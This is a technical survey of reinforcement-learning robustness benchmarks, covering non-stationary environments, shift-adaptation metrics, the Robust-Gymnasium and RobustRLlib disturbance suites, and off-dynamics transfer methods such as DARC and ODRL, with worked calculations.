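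These results measure how hard it is to learn in a changing environment more than how well a finished policy copes with something new, because the scores come from the last 100 training episodes, with no separate test. The cycles are also short. If each increase is the absolute value of a normal draw with the listed standard deviation, the pole at level 4 grows by about 0.16 per episode and completes a cycle in about 17 episodes. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, so the agent would have gone through the whole range well over a thousand times, which is closer to domain randomisation than to wear that a machine has never experienced before.

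In a separate experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG on the default tasks and then changed one parameter at a time. Many of these changes made the policy fail completely. They also tested combined disturbances on cart-pole. D4PG did almost as well as usual under each mild disturbance alone, but its score fell from 860 to 482 when they combined the mildest changes to the pole with delays, noise and faulty sensors.

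### What NS-Gym found

NS-Gym tests agents that trained in the original environment. Most of its six algorithms are planners, which simulate possible futures in a model of the environment before each move. If a planner is not notified of a change, its model keeps the old parameters. Detailed notification gives it a model with the current parameters but no information about later changes.

In the cart-pole drift test, the pole's mass starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.1 per step, so after 100 steps it is about 100 times its original value. Episodes last up to 2,500 steps. The table shows the average number of steps survived.

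| Algorithm | Without notification | With notification |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search (plans by simulating random futures) | 149 | 703 |
| PAMCTS (combines tree search with a learned policy; best setting) | 109 | 1,392 |
| AlphaZero (tree search guided by a neural network) | 251 | 204 |
| DDQN (a learned policy without planning) | 96 | 101 |

An accurate model greatly helped two of the planners, but NS-Gym's conclusion that notification generally improves performance is too strong. Its drift results allow 27 comparisons across four environments, counting PAMCTS's three settings separately. Notification raised the average in 14, lowered it in 10 and made no difference in three. Many of the differences are small compared with the noise.

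Planning for the worst case, as RATS does, also had mixed results. On a frozen lake, when the chance of moving in the intended direction fell from 0.7 to 0.4, RATS reached the goal in 60 per cent of episodes, compared with 22 per cent for DDQN. On a grid with a narrow bridge, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into a hole gives −1, RATS averaged −0.98 after the same change, the lowest of all the algorithms.

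In these single-jump tests, the change comes right after the first step, so the agent spends almost the whole episode in the new conditions and the result is nearly the same as in an ordinary zero-shot test. A jump halfway through the episode would show more about how an agent reacts to a change.

### Learning on the job

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should keep learning whenever they still receive a reward signal. They illustrate this with a pendulum whose joint rusts. The rust slows the pendulum in proportion to its speed and builds up faster and faster over a single 250,000-step episode. One agent learned throughout. Every 30,000 steps, they saved a copy of its policy and ran each copy without further learning.

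The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum. On the rusting one, the learner stayed close to its best performance, while the copies got worse because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff joint requires. The pattern held across 30 runs, which is good evidence that a fixed reaction to the current state becomes outdated. But the test did not include a frozen policy with memory, which might also have adapted.

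Because learning on a real machine can be dangerous, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adds safety constraints to versions of HalfCheetah and Ant whose dynamics change over time.

### Five kinds of change on one grid

Wibowo and colleagues compared different sources of change by altering each part of their five-part scheme separately in the same gridworld. The grid has 30 by 30 cells, ten obstacles and one goal, and the agent sees only the area around itself. DQN, A2C and PPO each trained for 400 episodes. One change occurred after episode 250, and the agents kept learning afterwards. Each result averages five runs.

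| Component | Up to episode 250 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts on the bottom side | It starts on the right side |
| Observation | The view matches the agent's surroundings | The image wraps round by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | The software uses the network's exact outputs | It rounds the outputs before choosing an action |
| Dynamics | The obstacles stand still | They move one cell per step |
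| Reward | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −0.1, −1 and +1 |

The obstacles keep moving after episode 250, but only the switch from standing still to moving is a shift.

Wibowo and colleagues measured the success rate over the preceding 50 episodes. Before the change, it averaged 0.96 for DQN, 0.81 for A2C and 0.73 for PPO. The next table shows the lowest rate after the change, the rate at the end, the recovery time in episodes and an overall adaptation score.

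| Algorithm | Component changed | Lowest | End | Recovery time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Starting state | 0.29 | 0.48 | 131 | 0.45 |
| DQN | Observation | 0.17 | 0.61 | 128 | 0.53 |
| DQN | Policy implementation | 0.72 | 0.77 | 68 | 0.76 |
| DQN | Dynamics | 0.66 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.84 |
| DQN | Reward | 0.46 | 0.68 | 90 | 0.66 |
| A2C | Starting state | 0.58 | 0.81 | 120 | 0.72 |
| A2C | Observation | 0.33 | 0.65 | 123 | 0.58 |
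| A2C | Policy implementation | 0.76 | 0.78 | 60 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Dynamics | 0.41 | 0.44 | 90 | 0.45 |
| A2C | Reward | 0.53 | 0.61 | 78 | 0.61 |
| PPO | Starting state | 0.33 | 0.62 | 88 | 0.57 |
| PPO | Observation | 0.54 | 0.90 | 87 | 0.73 |
| PPO | Policy implementation | 0.75 | 0.83 | 30 | 0.78 |
| PPO | Dynamics | 0.29 | 0.40 | 84 | 0.39 |
| PPO | Reward | 0.50 | 0.62 | 90 | 0.54 |

DQN coped best with moving obstacles, PPO with the distorted view, and A2C with a changed starting position. DQN and PPO each came last where the other led. A benchmark that tested only one of these changes would therefore have favoured whichever algorithm happened to suit it. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, especially for policy implementation, but DQN's lead with moving obstacles is much larger. The ranking also partly reflects how fast each algorithm learns, because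 the algorithms started from different levels and PPO was still improving when the change came.

### What the recovery time hides

Recovery time is the number of episodes from the change until the success rate has climbed from its lowest point to 0.90. With moving obstacles, recovery took 84 episodes for PPO and 91 for DQN, so PPO seems to have recovered slightly faster. But PPO ended with a success rate of 0.40, compared with 0.91 for DQN.

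This can happen because of the way recovery times are averaged. A run that never reaches the target counts as 150 episodes, the length of the period after the change. A run counts as 0 if its success rate never falls below its earlier average, or never falls below 0.90. An agent that had barely learned the task can therefore "recover" instantly, because its earlier average was already low. PPO's recovery time of exactly 30 after the policy-implementation change probably means that four runs counted as 0 and one as 150, in which case no run took close to 30 episodes. The share of runs that recovered, and the recovery times for those runs alone, would be more informative.

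Measuring success over 50 episodes also makes it harder to tell when performance changed. If an agent failed 50 times in a row and then succeeded every time, it would need 45 successes before the measure reached 0.90. The first episode after the change can move the measure by at most 0.02. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate impact of each change separately, but all their values lie between −0.020 and 0.004, so these values barely help in judging how badly the agents did at first.

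### The shift adaptation score

The score in the table combines several measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. Z_pre is the average success rate over the 50 episodes before the change, and Z_post is the average over the H = 150 episodes after it. Z_end is the final rate, and T is the recovery time. The recovery gain R is Z_end minus the lowest rate after the change. The calculation first adjusts Z_post towards the earlier level:

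Z_final = Z_post + [(1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)] × (Z_pre − Z_post)

The shift adaptation score (SAS) is then

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − R)(1 − Z_end)]

For DQN with moving obstacles, Z_pre = 0.958, Z_post = 0.804, Z_end = 0.912, T = 91 and R = 0.252:

Z_final = 0.804 + (0.196 / 1.196) × 0.154 = 0.829

SAS = √(0.829 × 0.912) / [1 + 0.607 × 0.748 × 0.088] = 0.870 / 1.040 = 0.836

Wibowo and colleagues report 0.837, because they calculated the score for each run and then averaged.

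The speed of recovery hardly matters here. An instant recovery would have raised the score to 0.87, and the slowest possible one would have lowered it to 0.82. The formula also has some odd effects. If DQN's lowest rate had been 0.40 instead of 0.66 and nothing else had changed, its score would have risen to 0.85, because the recovery gain would have been larger. If its average before the change had been only 0.804, the score would have been 0.82, even though its average would not have fallen. The SAS therefore measures a mixture of general competence and recovery, and a high value doesn't mean the agent lost little. Wibowo and colleagues recommend reporting the separate measurements alongside the SAS.

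### Following performance over time

*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) proposes analysing the whole series of returns. It describes three hypothetical agents that all average a return of 10 while conditions steadily worsen. One stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest but ends lowest. The average doesn't show that the third agent is the worst choice for long use.

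If the experimenter controls the change, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend running a second copy of the agent without it and calculating a difference in differences:

impact = (after − before, with the change) − (after − before, without it)

The second term removes any improvement or decline that would have happened anyway. DQN's average success rate fell by 0.15 when the obstacles began to move. Wibowo and colleagues' overall averages imply that the rate would otherwise have risen from 0.96 to about 0.99, so the impact was closer to −0.19. The total loss is the sum of the impact over all later episodes.

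Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the method on Atari agents. From halfway through each test, they altered the game images to mislead the agent's network. Under this attack, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. In a second demonstration, five agents jointly managed a simulated power system. Replacing some of them changed the dynamics for the rest, because each agent's teammates were part of its environment. Replacing one or two with agents trained in another group made little difference, but replacing three caused a large drop in performance. Replacing just one with an untrained agent caused an even larger drop.

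When nobody controls the timing, Fujimoto and colleagues instead fit a trend to the observed returns and forecast the next 100 episodes, with a range that should contain 99 per cent of future results. They call one agent significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the ranges do not overlap. The attacks on the Atari images came at random moments in this version, and PPO usually had the higher forecast, probably because it could recover between attacks, though the difference was significant only in Pong. This reversed the ranking of the two algorithms under the other schedule for the same kind of disturbance.

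This kind of forecast assumes that the recent trend will roughly continue. It would work reasonably well for a joint that rusts steadily, but it would miss the sudden improvement when somebody replaces the joint.

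## Test suites that combine many kinds of disturbance

An old machine may have stiff joints, noisy sensors and slow controls all at once. Cart-pole tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues showed that several mild disturbances can do far more damage together than separately, so testing one change at a time can make a policy look more robust than it is. Two later suites, Robust-Gymnasium (2025) and RobustRLlib (October 2026), let experimenters choose from many kinds of disturbance and combine them.

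### One disturbed step in Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines more than sixty existing tasks with a separate module that disturbs them. The tasks include walking robots, mazes, robot arms, many-jointed hands and a humanoid, as well as tasks with safety limits and tasks in which several agents share one body. The module has three parts, called disruptors. One alters the observations and rewards, one alters the actions, and one alters the environment.

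At each step t, the task produces a true state s_t and a true reward r_t. The step then runs as follows:

1. The observation disruptor turns them into s̃_t = D_s(s_t) and r̃_t = D_r(r_t), and the agent receives only these altered versions.
2. The agent chooses an action a_t from its policy π(·|s̃_t).
3. The action disruptor turns this action into ã_t = D_a(a_t).
4. The environment moves to the next state according to P(·|s_t, ã_t), where the environment disruptor may have changed P.

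The next state depends on the true state, whatever the agent observed. The return also counts the true rewards.

Cart-pole is simpler than the suite's own tasks, but it shows how the disruptors interact. Suppose again that the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right and is momentarily at rest. The observation disruptor subtracts 0.12 from the angle, so the agent receives −0.02 and pushes left when it should push right. The action disruptor reduces the push from 10 newtons to 8, and the environment disruptor halves the pole's length. The table gives the resulting angular acceleration. A negative number means the pole rotates back towards vertical.

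| Disturbance | Actual push | Angular acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 N right | −13.0 |
| Weak motor | 8 N right | −10.1 |
| Short pole | 10 N right | −26.0 |
| False reading | 10 N left | +16.1 |
| False reading and short pole | 10 N left | +32.2 |
| All three | 8 N left | +26.4 |

A short pole doubles the effect of a push, whether the push is correct or wrong. A weak motor hurts the agent when it pushes the right way but slightly protects it when it pushes the wrong way. An experimenter therefore can't calculate the combined result by testing each disturbance separately and adding up the results.

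Any disruptor can act randomly, for example by adding Gaussian noise, or adversarially. The environment disruptor can also change the robot's body, for example by lengthening a torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or its surroundings, for example by adding a second arm that gets in the way. The experimenter chooses whether a disturbance acts at every step or only occasionally, and whether it is present during training or only during testing.

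Gu and colleagues list noise on observations, actions and rewards for nearly all of the suite's sixty tasks, but they list changes to the environment mainly for the MuJoCo robots and some robot arms. The suite therefore has considerably fewer than sixty tasks for testing dynamics shifts.

### What Gu and colleagues found

Gu and colleagues plot most of their results as curves, so the table lists the numerical settings and describes the outcomes in words. They ran the single-agent experiments with three random seeds.

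| Algorithm and task | Disturbance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on HalfCheetah | Noise on observations or actions, with a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15 | Return fell as noise increased, especially if the policy had trained without noise |
| OMPO (built for changing dynamics) on Ant | Gravity from 9.8 to 19.6 m/s², wind from 0.8 to 1.2 | Return fell significantly |
| OMPO on Hopper | Torso length from 0.3 to 0.5, foot length from 0.29 to 0.49 | Return fell significantly |
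| RSC, ATLA and DBC (three robust methods) on opening a door | The door's distance and the handle's height change together | RSC was the most stable, though slow to train |
| CRPO and PCRPO (two safe-learning methods) on Walker2d | Noise on actions or on the safety cost, with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 | CRPO got worse quickly, while PCRPO did better with noise than without |
| Two multi-agent versions of PPO on HalfCheetah | Noise on observations, actions or rewards | Return fell, but by less when noise affected only some agents |

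In the gravity test, gravity during training follows 14.715 + 4.905 sin(0.5i), where i is a counter that keeps rising. It swings between normal and double gravity, averaging one and a half times normal. Gu and colleagues compare this with a robot under no disturbance, so some of the drop in performance may come from the extra weight rather than the variation. Their code can also hold gravity at 14.715, which would have been a better comparison.

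Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed the PPO results on HalfCheetah. Observation noise caused large losses at standard deviations of both 0.10 and 0.15. Action noise caused smaller losses, but they grew more between the two levels. Equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances, so these results do not show that bad sensors are worse than bad motors. Noise of 0.10 would obscure a joint angle that normally varies by 0.05, but would hardly matter for a speed that varies by 5.

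In another experiment, PPO trained with noisy rewards and then run without noise did better than PPO trained on clean rewards, though the gain was smaller at the higher noise level. Wibowo and colleagues point out that this compares differently trained policies and does not measure how one policy copes with false rewards. A trained policy does not use rewards to choose actions, so reward noise can affect it only during training.

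Gu and colleagues also used a language model as an adversary against PPO on Ant. They gave the model the current observation and the last two rewards and told it to return a slightly altered observation. PPO lost more reward under this attack than under uniform random noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500 steps. But their published example code passes the model's answer to the agent without checking that the change stays within the range, so the greater loss compared with random noise may reflect larger changes as well as better-chosen ones.

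Other researchers have since used similar designs. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on controllers that plan ahead, sorts its five test disturbances into the same three groups. It leaves out one task because changes to the physics crashed the simulator. *OmniPiano* (2026) has simulated hands play the piano while disruptors alter gravity, friction or the readings from the hands and keys. The fingering targets stay accurate, so the agent always receives correct information about what to play.

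### How RobustRLlib describes a disturbance

RobustRLlib focuses on comparing algorithms. Chen and colleagues describe every disturbance with the same seven fields. The table shows these fields for two of their settings, with invented seeds.

| Field | What it specifies | A motor that wears out | A noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the disturbance enters | Dynamics | Observation |
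| Factor | What it changes | Motor strength | Every reading |
| Mode | How it works | Non-stationary | Stochastic |
| Magnitude | How large it is | Down to 0.8 times normal | 0.10 of each reading's usual standard deviation |
| Resampling rule | When to draw a new value | Never | Every step |
| Schedule | How it develops over time | Steady decline over 1,000 steps | None |
| Seed | Which random draws to use | 1 | 2 |

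The second setting solves the problem of unequal noise by scaling the noise to each reading. The fields also make it easy to vary one aspect of a disturbance. For example, Chen and colleagues test the same motor with its strength held at 0.8 of normal, declining steadily, and cycling between 0.8 and 1.2. Each disturbance has its own stream of random numbers, so adding a second one does not change the draws for the first.

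RobustRLlib treats latency as a separate source of disturbance. On Hopper, one control step lasts 8 milliseconds. With a two-step delay, the robot carries out an action that the policy chose 16 milliseconds earlier, when its body was in a different position. This breaks the Markov assumption, because the next state also depends on earlier actions that the robot has yet to carry out. The suite can also delay observations, or vary how long the robot holds each action.

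Another source of disturbance, which Chen and colleagues call semantic shift, covers changes to the scene or the task, such as a blurred camera image or a goal in a new place. Some of these changes affect only what the agent sees, but moving the goal also changes which behaviour earns the reward.

### The design of the main comparison

The library contains 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. Some learn online by acting in the environment, and others learn offline from a fixed dataset. The main comparison covers all six standard algorithms and 14 of the robust ones. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. They rescaled the returns so they could average them across tasks.

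The 273 configurations consist of 220 in the main comparison, 44 in a closer study of individual sources, and nine in the compound tests. About 180 of them are distinct, because many settings count once for online algorithms and again for offline ones.

The main comparison also mostly tests dynamics shifts, a narrower range than the list of disturbance sources suggests. Of its 220 configurations, 212 change physical properties such as gravity, the robot's body, motor strength, friction or wind, and the other eight interfere with the agent's actions.

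Chen and colleagues sorted the configurations into four levels, from Q1 (closest to normal) to Q4. For the walking robots, Q1 multiplies a property by 0.9 or 1.1, and Q4 multiplies it by 0.6 or 1.4. The levels are less orderly elsewhere. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, motor strength is multiplied by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2 from Q1 to Q4, so Q4 may well be easier than Q3.

### How much robust training helped

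The robust methods' lead over the standard ones shrank from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4. Both groups' scores fell, and if each had halved, the lead would also have halved, to about 5.2 points. The smaller lead therefore does not necessarily mean that robust methods are especially weak against large changes.

The lead depends on both the robust technique and the quality of the ordinary algorithm it is built on. Chen and colleagues separate the two effects by also comparing each method with its base algorithm, where the library contains one.

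| Type of method | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Lead over its own base algorithm | Methods in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, with a changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Online, with a changed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Offline, with a changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Offline, with altered or added data | 7.6 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Offline, with generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 | 3 |

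The last type trains on possible futures generated by a learned model of the dynamics. About 7.3 points of its 9.8-point lead, apparently the best result in the table, come from IQL, a strong offline algorithm that all three methods build on. The remaining 2.5 points have a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.3 to 4.9, so the generated futures may have added nothing.

The online gains are clearer, since both intervals lie well above zero, but unequal training may inflate the first gain. That gain includes results for ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations, and for a variant called ATLA-SA. Both trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA study had it too. ATLA-SA also has a memory of 100 steps, which the standard PPO agent lacks. Isolating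 the adversary's benefit would require giving PPO the same memory and number of steps.

### Does a method work best against its intended target?

Chen and colleagues applied disturbances from different sources to Hopper. Among the online methods, domain randomisation with SAC did best against changed dynamics and delayed actions, while ATLA-SA did best against disturbed observations and actions. The best offline method varied with the source of the disturbance.

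Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict its strengths. This is fair, although the leading online methods each led on the disturbance they were designed for: domain randomisation on changed dynamics and ATLA-SA on false observations. Their targets did not predict their success on other disturbances. ATLA-SA penalises a policy for changing its action sharply after a small change in its observation, and the resulting smoother behaviour might also help a robot recover from small errors of movement.

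Nearly all these disturbances were tested on a single one-legged robot, so the ranking could easily differ on a robot that does not have to hop to stay upright. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the task and the exact disturbance.

### Several disturbances at once

The compound tests use settings adapted from two earlier robotics projects. One test uses Hopper, and the other uses Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object to a goal.

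| Source | Hopper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Friction × 0.38 to 1.06; body mass × 0.81 to 1.17; motor strength × 0.84 to 1.14; occasional pushes of 119 N | Arm mass × 0.03 to 32; object mass × 0.11 to 3.8; joint damping × 0.02 to 1,800; motor strength × 0.18 to 5.7 |
| Observation | None | Noise of 0.125 times each reading's usual standard deviation |
| Action | Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 | None |
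| Latency | Actions arrive one or two steps late | The time between decisions varies |
| Semantics | None | The goal moves by 0.25 m |

Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL, which they considered the strongest online and offline robust methods, under each source of disturbance separately and then under all of them together. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both Hopper and Pusher. The second-largest drop came from delay on Hopper, which cut the score by about two-thirds because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall, and from moving the goal on Pusher, which cut the score by about a quarter.

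Combining all the disturbances lowered scores more than any single one did, and both methods dropped below half of their nominal score. On Hopper, if delay alone leaves about a third of the score, the combination must leave even less.

These results are good evidence that methods which do well against single disturbances can fail against realistic mixtures. The evidence that dynamics shifts are the most dangerous kind is weaker, because the dynamics row combines four changes while the other rows contain at most one each. On Pusher, the heaviest arm also has about a thousand times the mass of the lightest. Both methods tested were designed to resist false observations. Domain randomisation, which had done best against changed dynamics, might have lost less performance in the dynamics row.

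### Robots, and what a success rate leaves out

Chen and colleagues also tested five versions of PPO on two simulated robots, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition. In one task, an arm must open a drawer more than 30 centimetres in 14 conditions outside the range used for randomised training. For instance, the cabinet's mass is 0.6 or 1.4 times normal, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 in training. A separate safety cost tracks the limits of the arm's joints, with a budget of 20 per episode.

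A benchmark that measured only success would have ranked PPO with domain randomisation equal to SPiDR, a method that adds a safety constraint. Both opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 0 per cent for PPO with domain randomisation.

The domain randomisation method was trained without a joint-limit constraint, so its training did not require the policy to stay within the budget. The experiment shows that robustness to changed physics does not ensure safety, but it does not show that domain randomisation makes robots unsafe. A designer who cares about the joints has to include joint limits in both the training objective and the test.

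On the other robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the episodes in which actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. Their returns were measured under different conditions, such as slippery ground and heavier limbs, and were a poor indicator of this weakness.

The last test uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one, π0.5, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms. At the largest disturbance levels tested, it kept 95% of its normal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the camera images were blurred. The size of a visual change was a poor predictor of how much performance fell. Brightening altered the images about seven times as much as blurring did but barely reduced performance, probably because the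 edges of the parts remained visible.

The score measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, not how often they insert the battery. A small error in position could ruin the insertion but barely lower the score. The result comes from one model on one task, so it is only suggestive. Still, it points to a gap in many older benchmarks, which change masses and friction but give the policy exact numerical readings instead of images.

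### Why the 2018 results pointed the other way

Packer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that plain algorithms generalised better than specialised ones, while Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that robust methods did better on average. The two studies define these categories differently. Packer and colleagues counted A2C and PPO as plain even when they were trained on random physical parameters. Chen and colleagues counted such training, known as domain randomisation, as a robust method, and trained their standard algorithms only on the normal task. Both studies found that varied training helped.

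Training access cannot explain the whole difference. Domain randomisation is one of the 14 robust methods in the main comparison, and the online methods that train with the normal physics also beat their base algorithms by 5.5 points on average. Some of that gain may come from ATLA's longer training.

The choice of tasks probably matters as well. In the 2018 benchmark, EPOpt improved PPO's ability to generalise on Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, which have continuous actions, but made PPO worse on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, which have discrete actions. Packer and colleagues suspected that continuous actions were important for EPOpt's success. The main 2026 comparison uses only tasks with continuous actions, so it resembles the half of the 2018 benchmark where EPOpt helped.

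Newer base algorithms may be another reason. A robustness technique can do little if the agent never learns the ordinary task, as happened to EPOpt with A2C in 2018. The base algorithm still mattered in the 2026 results. Algorithms such as SAC, which reuse old experience, generally did better on the walking robots, while those such as PPO, which learn from recent experience, did better at car racing and in a maze.

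RobustRLlib does not include EPOpt or RL², so its results do not show that the specialised methods of 2018 would do better today. Differences in tasks and training access seem the most convincing explanations, because both are visible in the designs of the two studies. A direct test would give every algorithm the same varied environments and amount of training, and include tasks with both kinds of action.

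## Transfer with a small amount of data from the changed environment

Most of the policies described so far were trained without data from the changed environment. In practice, a designer can often collect a little data there before testing. Off-dynamics reinforcement learning studies how to combine this data with plentiful data from the source environment.

Lyu and colleagues define the problem with a source and a target environment that share states, actions, rewards and starting distribution, and differ only in their dynamics. They judge the agent only by its return in the target environment.

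In both the original and the changed environment, the agent can either choose actions and observe the results live or learn from a fixed dataset of recorded steps. This gives four settings, shown here with invented examples.

| Source | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Live | A simulator, and a robot that can run for a few hours |
| Recorded | Live | Logs from a retired robot, and its replacement |
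| Live | Recorded | A simulator, and a few logs from a machine too dangerous to experiment on |
| Recorded | Recorded | Logs from an old machine and a new one |

A fixed dataset is harder to use because the agent can't try actions that weren't recorded. In ODRL, the benchmark of Lyu and colleagues, an agent that interacts with both environments gets 1 million steps in the source and 0.1 million in the target. A fixed target dataset holds only 5,000 transitions, or 10,000 for mazes. Lyu and colleagues kept the target data scarce because existing algorithms can learn well from a large target dataset without the source.

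### Correcting the reward with two classifiers

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) studied the setting where the agent can interact live with both the source and target environments. Its method, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), trains the agent in the source but adjusts its rewards. It lowers the reward for steps that the target would rarely produce and raises it for steps that are more likely in the target than in the source.

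The first demonstration of DARC uses a small grid, where the agent walks from the top left corner to the bottom left. An obstacle blocks the direct route in the target environment but not in the source. An ordinary agent trained in the source walks straight towards the goal, which fails in the target. DARC penalises the steps that the obstacle would block, so the agent learns to walk around it even while training in the source.

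The correction comes from comparing two distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. The first describes ideal behaviour in the target, with high-reward trajectories more probable:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₁) · ∏ P_target(s′|s,a) · exp(Σ r)

The second describes what the policy π does in the source:

q(τ) = p(s₁) · ∏ P_source(s′|s,a) · π(a|s)

DARC tries to make q resemble p by minimising the average of log q − log p over the policy's own trajectories. The starting terms cancel, and the rest amounts to maximising the average of

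Σ [r + Δr − log π(a|s)], where Δr = log P_target(s′|s,a) − log P_source(s′|s,a)

The term −log π(a|s), which rewards the agent for varying its actions, is already part of standard algorithms such as SAC, so only Δr is new.

Nobody needs to know the two transition probabilities to calculate Δr. One classifier estimates whether a transition came from the source or the target after seeing s, a and s′. A second classifier makes the same estimate from s and a alone. By Bayes' rule,

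Δr = log [P(target|s,a,s′) / P(source|s,a,s′)] − log [P(target|s,a) / P(source|s,a)]

Suppose an agent tries to step forward from one cell 1,000 times in the source and 100 times in the target. It succeeds 900 times in the source but 30 times in the target, where the floor is slippery. After a successful step, the odds that it happened in the target are 30 to 900, or 1/30. Before the outcome is known, the odds are 100 to 1,000, or 1/10. The correction is therefore log(1/30) − log(1/10) = log(1/3) ≈ −1.1, which is the log of the true ratio of success rates, 0.3 to 0.9.

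With the first classifier alone, the correction would be log(1/30) ≈ −3.4, and most of that penalty would reflect how often the agent had visited the cell in each environment. Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC did considerably worse without the second classifier.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the source and stores the transitions. On every tenth round, it also acts in the target.
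2. Both classifiers train on the stored transitions, with random noise added to their inputs so that they don't memorise the few target examples.
3. The program adds Δr to the reward of each source transition.
4. SAC updates the policy using the source transitions and their corrected rewards.

DARC uses the target data only to train its classifiers, but it did well on four tasks with simulated robots. In three, a joint that worked in the source was disabled in the target. In the fourth, an obstacle stopped HalfCheetah from running backwards. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target while using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. On two tasks, training in the source and then continuing in the target worked about as well as DARC.

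Another experiment removed the task reward. In the source environment, a humanoid's episode lasted 300 steps whether or not it fell, while in the target a fall ended the episode. With DARC, the humanoid learned to stay on its feet for nearly the whole episode, because an episode could continue after a fall only in the source.

### When the correction fails

DARC assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. If a robot can jump a gap only in the target's lower gravity, no change to the rewards will let it practise the jump in the source. DARC sometimes works even when this assumption fails, as it did when HalfCheetah could bounce off the obstacle only in the target.

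DARC assumes that the best policy for the target also earns a similar return in the source. Under this assumption, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's policy is close to optimal in the target, losing at most twice the permitted difference between the two returns. A reversed motor would badly violate the assumption, since the right pushes in the target would be wrong in the source.

Eysenbach and colleagues emphasise that their method needs a source with enough randomness. In cart-pole, for example, the dynamics are deterministic, so if the target has a longer pole, nearly every push leads to a next state that is impossible in the other environment. The exact correction would be minus infinity almost everywhere, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one push to another. Designers can add noise to the source or combine several sources.

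Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC worked best where the source environment allowed many solutions and only some of them failed in the target environment. An obstacle or a stuck joint fits this description well, and better than a change in gravity, which affects almost every movement.

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) points out that a policy trained with DARC usually performs worse after transfer. DARC makes the agent's movements in the source resemble ideal movements in the target, but the same policy moves differently under the target's dynamics. The paper proposes training a new policy to imitate, in the target, the movements DARC produced in the source.

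### The tasks in ODRL

Papers on these methods had mostly used their own environments, which made the results hard to compare. ODRL provides 122 common tasks.

| Environment | What changes | Levels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four walking robots | Friction | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal | 16 |
| Four walking robots | Gravity | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times normal | 16 |
| Four walking robots | How far certain joints rotate | Easy, medium, hard | 24 |
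| Four walking robots | Size of the limbs or torso | Easy, medium, hard | 24 |
| Ant in a maze | Position of the walls | Six layouts for each of three maze sizes | 18 |
| Robot hand | How far the thumb and index finger bend | 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of normal | 12 |
| Robot hand | Size of the segments in the other four fingers | 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 of normal | 12 |

Ant's hips, for example, normally turn 30 degrees each way, and the three levels reduce this to 24, 15 and 6 degrees. The hand has to twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball, and the objects stay the same.

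In the mazes, the robot, the starting point and the goal stay the same. The small maze can be empty, have a block in the centre, or have walls in shapes such as an L or a Z. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Moving a wall is like moving the lava in a gridworld, except that the agent must also control eight joints to walk.

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100 in the changed environment. Lyu and colleagues ran each method with five seeds and mostly used one configuration per method, so some methods might have done better with more tuning.

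### What the experiments support

Running every method on every task would have been too expensive, so some of ODRL's conclusions rest on much more evidence than others.

| Finding | Tasks behind it |
|---|---|
| No method leads everywhere | 24 (16 walking, 4 maze, 4 hand) |
| No method earns meaningful returns in altered mazes | 4 |
| Plain SAC trained on pooled data is often competitive | 24, though its good results come mainly from the 16 walking tasks |
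| A larger shift is not always harder | 2 in the main text, 8 more in the appendix |
| Source performance does not reliably indicate target performance | 2 |

The first finding is the best supported. PAR, which penalises source transitions that fit badly with patterns learned from target data, did best on the walking tasks but failed in the mazes and with the hand. Only DARC and a closely related method did comparatively well with the hand. The related method uses the classifiers' ratio to weight each source transition instead of changing its reward.

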